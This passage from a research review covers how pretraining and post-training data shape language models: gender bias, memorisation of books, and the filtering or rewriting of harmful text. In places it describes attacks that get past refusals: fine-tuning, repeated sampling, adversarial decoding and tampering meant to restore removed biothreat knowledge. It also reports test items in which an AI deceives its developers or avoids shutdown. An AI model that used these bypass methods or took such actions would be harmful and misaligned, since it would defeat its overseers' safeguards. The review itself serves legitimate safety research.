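where n is the number of occupations, Mₒ is the female share of the model's texts about occupation o, and Dₒ is the female share in Dolma. The table gives the shift in percentage points, with three sectors as examples.

| Version of OLMo 7B | All occupations | Construction | Architecture and engineering | Life and social science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −8.5 | −7.3 | −7.1 | −5.4 |
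| After supervised fine-tuning | +10.5 | +4.9 | +20.7 | +31.6 |
| Instruct | +27.1 | +10.0 | +50.9 | +51.8 |

The base model exaggerated the gender imbalance in Dolma. The Instruct model over-represented women in most occupations, but much less so in manual work, so it partly kept the stereotype that manual jobs are for men.

A score that ignores direction would not show this reversal. On average, an occupation was 25 points from an even split in Dolma, 35 points in the base model's texts and 25 points in the Instruct model's. By that measure, the Instruct model was as biased as the corpus, although its bias was mostly in the opposite direction.

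Some of the base model's exaggeration may come from the counting method. If 70% of gendered words are male and each text contains two, chosen independently, both are male in 49% of texts and both are female in 9%. Once the mixed texts are discarded, 84% of the rest count as male. Real texts usually use one gender for each person, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it would still push the result in the direction that Thaler and colleagues observed.

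Decoding and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variance in the female share. Decoding could still affect gender bias, because the temperatures were only 0.7 and 1.0, and the differences between occupations were so large that even a noticeable shift in all of them would explain little of the variance.

### Changes that the later data does not explain

Thaler and colleagues also looked for the source of the shift towards women. The supervised fine-tuning data was more balanced than Dolma, with 61% male and 39% female associations. In the preference data, the chosen answers were less skewed towards men than the rejected ones, with an average imbalance of 12.8% compared with 20.4%. These differences could explain a move towards balance, but both datasets still leaned male, so their proportions alone cannot explain why the Instruct model over-represented women.

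*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found the same kind of mismatch in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. Four checkpoints of the model wrote 9,600 stories about fictional workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning as in the base model, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If 20% of the base model's workers in an occupation were women, an increase of 3.14 times in the odds would raise that share to 44%.

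The confidence intervals for the three stages overlap, so the steady rise from stage to stage is less certain than the difference from the base model. The base model also needed a different prompt, which may explain part of that difference. Occupation mattered far more than training stage. Secretaries were the most likely to be women and carpenters the least likely.

Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, but mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither pattern explains the shift. A model could have learned a general habit, such as giving invented characters women's names, from examples that mention none of these occupations, and counting words near job titles would not detect that.

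OLMo 3's base model already over-represented women relative to the US workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers screened, whereas the first OLMo base model under-represented them. One possible reason is the instruction data in the middle stage of OLMo 3's training.

Post-training also reversed a gender difference in the stories. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, the base model's stories about women varied more in content than its stories about men. After each post-training stage, the stories about men varied more, so pretraining alone cannot explain that difference.

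Temperature had a larger effect here than in the earlier study. Each increase of one standard deviation, about 0.29, multiplied the odds that the worker was female by 0.71. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, the lowest and highest values tested, would multiply those odds by about 0.4, which would cancel most of the effect of post-training. Researchers who trace a model's gender balance to its data therefore need to hold the temperature fixed.

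### How early stereotypes appear

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints to find out when models acquire bias. They used CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which use sentence pairs to test whether a model gives a higher probability to a stereotype or its opposite. They also tried multiple-choice questions, but early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer or kept choosing the same letter.

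In OLMo 2 1B, bias rose fastest during the first 6.82% of pretraining and then stayed fairly level. In a separate run with more frequent checkpoints, the share of CrowS-Pairs items on which the model preferred the stereotype rose from 46.1% before training to 57.7% after 20,000 steps, about 1% of full pretraining. The model's general language ability also improved over this period.

A score of 50% is not always a neutral baseline. An untrained model has random weights and has learned no stereotypes, yet it scored the stereotypical sentence higher in only 20.7% of the pairs about religion. Features such as sentence length can cause this. After 20,000 training steps, the figure had doubled to 41.4%. The model had moved strongly towards religious stereotypes, but a comparison with 50% would suggest a bias against them.

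To connect these preferences with the corpus, Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. For words u and v,

PMI(u, v) = log₂(P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)))

where P(u) and P(v) are how often each word occurs, and P(u, v) is how often they occur near each other, in this case within 40 words. For each sentence pair, the researchers took the word for the group or subject, u, and calculated

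Δ = PMI(u, stereotypical word) − PMI(u, opposite word)

Suppose that a corpus of a million words contains "nurse" 1,000 times and "gentle" and "tough" 500 times each. If "nurse" appears near "gentle" 80 times and near "tough" 20 times, the PMI values are log₂ 160 and log₂ 40, or 7.3 and 5.3. Their difference is 2, so the association with "gentle" is four times (2²) as strong. If "tough" were twice as common but still appeared near "nurse" only 20 times, the difference would rise to 3. Both PMI values are high partly because a 40-word window captures many chance pairings, but subtracting one value from the other removes that effect.

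The researchers then tested whether the models showed a stronger stereotypical preference on sentence pairs with a larger Δ, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. They found no positive correlation before training. From step 2,000 onwards, there was a significant positive correlation in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B on both benchmarks, and in OLMo 2 it remained fairly stable through later training.

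The PMI test is better evidence than the fact that bias and language ability rose together, since almost any two things a model learns early will rise together. It compares different sentences within the same checkpoint, so it links particular preferences to particular patterns in the text. The link is still a correlation. A phrase that often appears near a group's name may also appear alongside other text from which the model learns the same stereotype. The researchers also estimated the patterns from a sample of each corpus.

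### Different seeds and different data

The pretraining corpus doesn't fully determine a model's bias scores, because models trained on the same text can score differently. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. Overall scores were similar, ranging from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet, but scores for bias about physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. That category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the gap amounts to 14 pairs. A score on such a small category is therefore weak evidence that a model learned a particular prejudice from its corpus.

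They also compared 25 models with a billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens from a different data recipe. The table shows some of the results. DCLM-Baseline is a filtered web corpus.

| Pretraining data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| Dolma 1.7 without its FLAN instruction data | 55.3% | 61.4% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2% | 61.9% |
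| 75% DCLM-Baseline, 25% Dolma 1.7 | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| Top 10% of DCLM-Baseline by a general quality filter | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| Top 10% of DCLM-Baseline by an educational filter | 55.4% | 60.3% |
| Top 3% of DCLM-Baseline by an educational filter | 52.0% | 60.0% |

Few changes to the pretraining data had a consistent effect on bias scores. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. Mixing two corpora could produce a higher StereoSet score than either produced alone. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by general quality lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 1.9 points for DCLM-Baseline but raised it by 3.7 points for a different web corpus.

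Many of these differences are no larger than the differences between random seeds. The standard deviation of the overall CrowS-Pairs score was 1.8 points across the 25 recipes and 1.2 points across the ten seeds, and the scores for physical appearance varied more between seeds than between recipes. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models differ in size and architecture. But each recipe has only one model in these results, so a gap of a point or two between recipes could easily be due to chance.

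The educational filter is the clearest exception. Keeping only the top 3% of documents lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 7.2 points, more than the whole range across seeds. The looser version of the filter also lowered the score, but by less. The StereoSet score fell by only about 2 points. The choice of pretraining text can therefore change measured bias, but the size of the change depends on the test.

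### Why studies of post-training seem to disagree

Yahia and colleagues conclude that post-training largely preserves bias, whereas the two OLMo studies found that it substantially increased the share of women in generated texts. However, Yahia and colleagues scored the probability of ready-made sentences, while the OLMo studies counted what the models wrote.

A general shift towards women can leave stereotypes about occupations unchanged. Suppose that a base model writes 80% of nurses and 20% of engineers as women. If post-training multiplies the odds by 3.14 for both, the shares become 93% and 44%. A count of women would show a large change, but the odds that a nurse is a woman would still be 16 times the odds that an engineer is. When both sentences in a pair describe the same group, a general preference for writing about women has little effect on which sentence is more probable.

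This is probably not the whole explanation. Thaler and colleagues found only a low to moderate correlation between the share of women in Dolma and in the model's texts after post-training, so the differences between occupations had changed too. The form of the input may also matter. Post-training mostly teaches a model to answer requests, and a sentence pair contains no request, so the test may miss changes that appear only in answers. None of the three studies compared stories and sentence pairs on the same model, a comparison that would show how much each explanation contributes.

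Yahia and colleagues also examined how models compute these preferences. They disrupted the model's representation of the group or subject word, restored one internal state at a time, and measured

recovery = (restored − disrupted) / (original − disrupted)

where each term is the strength of the preference for the stereotypical sentence. If the preference falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and restoring one state brings it back to 0.07, that state recovers half of it. In small OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models, the same parts of the network mattered before and after post-training. States copied from the base model worked almost as well in the tuned model as its own did, and the reverse was also true.

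The strength of the preferences changed only modestly. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. These results fit the view that the stereotypes came from pretraining and survived post-training. However, post-training had barely changed these models' weights. The typical cosine similarity between matching weight matrices was at least 0.987, where 1 means they point in the same direction. States from two models this similar would probably be interchangeable for many tasks, not just those that involve bias.

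### When a model copies its training text

An exact copy of a long passage is the most direct evidence that an output came from the training data. A short match is weaker evidence because a model may predict a common phrase without having memorized the passage. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, separated copying from prediction by comparing Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data with similar passages written after its training ended. Under greedy decoding, the model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent copying was ordinary prediction.

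With 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages but only one of the 5,000 supposedly unseen passages. That passage turned out to contain text that had been available earlier. This comparison requires knowing what was in the training data, which is another reason to use OLMo.

Copying varies greatly from book to book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had memorised little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The researchers calculated the probability that a model would continue a passage with its exact next 50 tokens. The table shows how much of a book lies within at least one 50-token passage that reaches a given probability.

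| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, first Harry Potter novel | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, first Harry Potter novel | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, first Harry Potter novel | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

A passage with a probability of 50% would appear in about half of attempts. Even 1% is very high for exact text, since 50 tokens with a probability of 90% each have a combined probability of only 0.5%. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contained the exceptions, so an average over many books would hide them.

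Repetition probably explains part of the difference between books. *ParaPO* (2025) summarises earlier research showing that larger models memorise more, and that models memorise frequently repeated text more readily. Popular books are widely quoted, so their text reaches the corpus from many sources.

When a passage appears in many documents, it is also harder to identify which one a model learned it from. Microsoft did not train Phi-4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model still reproduced parts of one. These were well-known quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from other documents. An exact match can therefore show that a model learned a passage without identifying the source document.

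### How decoding affects copying

Greedy decoding either reproduces a passage every time or never does. Sampling gives each passage a probability in between, so it can reveal memorised text that greedy decoding misses. Suppose a 50-token passage has two candidate tokens at every position, and the correct one has a probability of 98%. In a second passage, one correct token has a probability of 40% and is the model's second choice. The softmax formula gives the following chances of an exact copy.

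| Decoding | Every correct token is the first choice | One correct token is the second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 83% | 30% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 36% | 15% |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 0.13% | 0.06% |

High temperatures, which make refusals less reliable, also make long exact copies very unlikely. A copy requires the right token at all 50 positions, while a harmful answer can take many forms.

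Measurements on real models confirm that greedy decoding misses some memorised text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of reproducing one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly when it sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different version, so a test that counts only exact greedy copies would have missed the passage. The next table gives the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B reproduced under each method.

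| Decoding and success rule | Exact copy | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one answer | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Top-k sampling, at least a 0.1% chance | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The sampling figures are higher partly because the sampling rule counts even a passage that would appear only once in a thousand attempts. Someone would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing such a passage. The near-exact sampling figure is a lower bound because the method can miss copies.

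Developers can pretrain a model in ways that make it less likely to copy its training data. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open models trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training signal so that the model does not learn whole passages word for word. To test it, the developers added passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, to the corpus at known frequencies. The protection held under both greedy decoding and top-p sampling. Testing with greedy decoding alone could have missed memorised text, because greedy decoding can make a model repeat itself.

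A model's weights can also contain evidence that it was trained on a passage, even when nobody could realistically get the model to produce that passage. In their study of matched texts, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some of the remaining passages would take more than 10²¹ attempts to produce.

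Evidence about personal data is thinner in these studies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues included the Enron emails, a public collection of real company correspondence in the Pile, in their tests of near-exact copying. In larger Pythia models, exact copies made up a much larger share of the combined probability of exact and near-exact copies. This matters for privacy because a single wrong digit can make a phone number useless, whereas a novel with a few altered words is still recognisable. But the result covers emails in general and doesn't show how often the models would reveal private details.

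The book measurements used base models, so they show what the weights contain but not how often an assistant would output it. Larsen found refusals least consistent in the copyright category, so repeated sampling may also extract some of this text from safety-trained models. However, Larsen's judge model could not distinguish real copies from imitations.

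## Does removing harmful text from the pretraining data help?

Removing technical knowledge from the pretraining data seems to help more than removing toxic language. A model that never learned a piece of technical knowledge cannot output it under any sampling settings, and further training adds it back only slowly. With toxic language, one experiment found that models trained on more of it were easier to control afterwards. But anyone with the weights can switch off some of those controls, which leaves a model that writes more toxic text than one trained on cleaner data.

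### How much harmful text web corpora contain

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used GPT-4o to label three million web pages, one million each from Common Crawl (a public archive of the web) and from C4 and FineWeb (two cleaned-up corpora built from it). The labels covered hate and violence, sexual content, illegal activities, self-harm, and ideological harm such as health disinformation. A page counted as harmful if it promoted one of these, and as topical if it only discussed one, as a news report or an addiction clinic's website might. Depending on the corpus, 2.1% to 4.1% of pages were harmful and 3.4% to 10.6% were topical. Even at 2.1%, a corpus of 500 billion tokens would contain about 10 billion tokens of harmful text, if harmful pages are of average length.

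These shares are rough estimates. In a test on 491 pages that experts had also labelled, GPT-4o flagged 79% of the harmful pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were harmful. About a third of the test pages were harmful, far more than on the web, so probably more than 13% of its flags in the main survey were wrong. It found only 61% of the pages that promoted hate or violence, partly because it confused them with pages that reported hateful incidents.

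The measured share of toxic text can depend more on the counting method than on the corpus. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a word list flagged 0.01% of C4's documents as toxic, while a classifier flagged 5.75%. The first figure is low partly because C4's creators had already used their own word list to remove pages. That list was incomplete, since C4 still contained 158,000 uses of offensive terms for minorities. The second figure may be too high, because the classifier checked each sentence separately and a document counted as toxic if even one sentence was flagged. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless sentence in 1,000, it would flag almost 5% of harmless 50-sentence documents.

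### Whose text filters remove

According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), most filters block whole websites, remove documents that contain listed words, or use a classifier to score each document. Blocking websites removes a lot of pornography but does little about abuse on ordinary sites. The other two methods make many mistakes about context. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones usually describe filters only in general terms.

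Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Their conclusion that filtering affects women most holds only for the filters aimed at harmful text. Two filters aimed at low-quality text removed far more mentions, especially of men. One of them removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women.

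Filters also remove some dialects more than others. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans use. In 12 pretraining corpora, an automatic classifier identified it in well under 1% of documents, and in as few as 0.007% in one corpus. C4 shows the effect of a word list most directly, because versions filtered with and without the list are both public. The list cut the whole corpus by 8%, from about 395 million documents to 365 million, but cut the documents classified as African American Language by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604.

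Deas and colleagues found a similar tendency in newer filters. They ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web documents, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Some of this gap may be due to content rather than dialect. Nearly 15% of the African American Language documents in the unfiltered C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which often contain words that filters target. Most of the filters were also more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than lyrics or social media posts.

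The dialect classifier made many mistakes too. Native speakers checked a sample of the C4 documents it had selected and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Of the texts in the filtered C4 that did have such features, they thought about half were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and some came from companies' social media accounts. They also thought about a quarter reinforced stereotypes, although they agreed with one another very little about this. The word list therefore removed much of the dialect but left caricatures of it in. Deas and colleagues examined only the corpora, so they did not measure how much this changes a model's behavior.

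### Rewriting harmful text

Developers can put harmful text in a safer context instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and used the higher of two classifiers' scores so that they would miss few harmful pages. Such classifiers can be badly wrong. One model they tested for the job gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

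They then changed the pretraining data for models with 1.7 billion parameters in four ways:

- A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, conversations and other formats that explain why the material is sensitive.
- Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and gives a reason.
- Those dialogues also became educational articles about the ethics of each case.
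- A special marker, or harm tag, appeared at random positions throughout unsafe text, so that the model would learn to associate the tag with harm.

Maini and colleagues' headline result is a fall in attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%, measured after they had further trained their safety-trained models on grade-school mathematics problems. Such training is harmless in itself but can weaken refusals. Before this step, every version had an attack success rate near zero.

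| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same plus ethics articles | 20.0% |
| The same plus harm tags | 8.4% |

Filtering alone did not help. The model trained only on the safest pages did slightly worse than the one trained on everything, perhaps because its training data lacked the kind of request it needed to refuse. The five-point difference could also be partly chance. All of the improvement came from text the researchers added, and this text did not reduce general ability. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 42.8% with unfiltered data and 42.9% with the rewritten pages, dialogues and articles.

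The harm tags also allow a special decoding procedure. At each step, the software estimates how likely the tag is to follow each candidate continuation, then discards the half of the candidates with the highest probabilities. Someone who runs the weights with an ordinary decoder loses this protection.

The result for the base models is more relevant to adversarial decoding. Maini and colleagues turned harmful requests into unfinished texts and had base models complete them. The attack success rate was 44% for the standard base model and 11% for the one trained on the new pretraining data. The test resembles adversarial decoding that fixes the start of an answer, and the result suggests that a bypass would bring back less harmful behavior in a model trained on the new data. Maini and colleagues did not report tests at high temperatures.

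### Removing technical knowledge

The best evidence for filtering concerns knowledge rather than tone. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They searched each document for 6,178 technical terms. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of them, 8.4% of the main corpus. A milder version sent such documents from the final stage of training to a small classifier, which restored the ones it judged harmless. Even the most computationally demanding filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

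The word list was deliberately broad. In one test, it caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of those it flagged were harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge that is related to biological threats but not dangerous in itself. A model can beat chance on the original test without knowing the biology, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

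| Model | Options shown | Options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Stricter filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The strictly filtered model did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. It stayed above chance when they were shown, so it may have kept some relevant knowledge or used other clues in the options. The milder filter had almost no effect on general knowledge.

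The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models with those safeguards. They were also the most resistant models under every kind of tampering except an attack on the model's internal activity, which worked only when the options were visible.

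One study compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model after pretraining to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking soon failed when the models were trained further, even on Wikipedia articles alone. Training on the same articles did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

This protection has limits. The tampering took about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined group could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power, since WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. The filtered models could also answer questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses held when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied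 a passage.

The models were also small by current standards and trained on 550 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the text used for Olmo 3. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related material.

### The case for leaving some toxic text in

Toxic language may be different. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on C4 and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with many abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models with different random seeds at each level.

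Their explanation starts from the way a model represents concepts. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal states. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure how entangled concept i is by its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. Their overlap is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.9 with the direction for medical language. Moving the model's internal state one unit away from toxicity would also move it 0.9 units along the medical direction, and the model's writing about medicine would suffer. With an overlap of 0.3, the shift along the medical direction would be a third as large.

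In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 features, a feature rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added more examples of it. They expected toxicity to behave the same way. To check, they trained simple classifiers to distinguish toxic from harmless statements using the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. But the model trained with 4chan text had more heads with very high accuracy, which matters because the next step used only the 30 most accurate heads.

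That step was activation steering, which pushes the outputs of those heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. The table compares models trained with 0% and 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores come from the Perspective API, on a scale from 0 to 100. ToxiGen is a set of machine-generated statements about 13 demographic groups. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

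| Model and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% 4chan, no treatment | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no treatment | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 0% 4chan, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 0% 4chan, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 0% 4chan, preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
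| 10% 4chan, preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it. With weak steering, its ToxiGen score fell to less than half that of the other model, at almost the same loss. It also scored lower than the other model did under strong steering, which damaged ordinary prediction much more. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the pretraining data, the benefit shrank, although the steered models still scored lower than the one trained without 4chan text.

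The experiment cannot show that toxicity itself was what helped, because 4chan text is also informal and conversational, and the models given it were trained on more text overall. C4 also contained some toxic text, as the earlier counts show, so the experiment compared training on a little toxic text with training on a lot of it.

Li and colleagues also used an automated search for wording that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the search succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the model without 4chan text and 82% for the model with 10% 4chan text. Strong steering lowered the rates to 46% and 38.5%. The gap under steering is 15 requests, or about one and a half standard errors if the two results are independent, so it could be chance. Strong steering also raised the loss much more in the model with 4chan text, so some attacks on that model may have failed because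 its writing got worse rather than because it was more resistant.

### Why knowledge and style differ

O'Brien and colleagues propose a way to reconcile these results. Technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. Toxicity and willingness to help with a harmful request are tendencies that require no precise facts, so a model can learn them from ordinary language and whatever examples remain.

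The size of web corpora supports this explanation. If a 500-billion-token corpus contains 10 billion tokens of harmful text and a filter catches 79% of it, about 2 billion tokens remain, which is plenty for a model to learn how insults and threats sound. A rare laboratory fact may appear in only a few documents, so a filter that catches 98% of such documents has a good chance of removing them all.

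O'Brien and colleagues also retested two of the models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one to training on harmful examples. It was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance, which suggests that a model can pick up the missing behavior from the prompt. Both models were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

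Repeated sampling can get past a refusal, but it is much less likely to recover missing facts. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and a model with the relevant knowledge gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. It would produce a fully correct version in 35% of attempts. A model that guesses among four options at each step would do so about once in a million attempts, and a user who lacked the knowledge could not tell which attempt was right.

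Adversarial decoding that uses a second model may be an exception. If the second model has knowledge that the first lacks, it could supply the relevant tokens, much as a passage in the prompt did in the study by O'Brien and colleagues.

### When an adversary switches off the steering

Steering does not change a model's stored weights, so anyone with a copy of them can leave it out. The table's untreated rows apply to that case. In those rows, 10% 4chan text raised toxicity by 8 points on ToxiGen and 15 on RealToxicityPrompts, while success rates for the automated attack were about the same. On this evidence, adding toxic text makes an open-weight model worse if its only later protection is steering.

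Preference training is a stronger argument for keeping toxic text in the pretraining data because it changes the weights, so switching decoders does not remove it. It lowered toxicity much more in the model pretrained with 10% 4chan text. This advantage also held on RealToxicityPrompts, which supplies the start of a text and so resembles one form of adversarial decoding. But Li and colleagues did not try to undo the preference training, and doing so could bring back the more toxic text this model produced before it. A simple first test would be to raise the temperature for both preference-trained models and compare their toxicity.

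### Adding good examples

Developers can also try to change the base model's tendencies directly, so that a bypass has less bad behavior to expose. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this for a different kind of behavior, the choices a model makes when playing an AI assistant. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora that differed only in their text about AI. Each test question described a situation and offered an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown.

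| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, so removing text can sometimes change a model's tendencies as well as its knowledge. Adding good examples helped much more, as it did in the study by Maini and colleagues. The added text described situations like those in the main questions, which might have made the test too easy, but the model did equally well on held-out questions that the added text didn't cover.

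The difference lasted through identical supervised and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. Adding the examples only in the last tenth of base training brought most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model. The method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

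In a result that resembles the 4chan experiment, the model with extra text about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices after later training than the model trained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, suggest that later training can suppress a behavior more easily if the model was trained on many examples of it. But some other ways of adding such text left a lasting increase in misaligned choices, so the benefit is not reliable.
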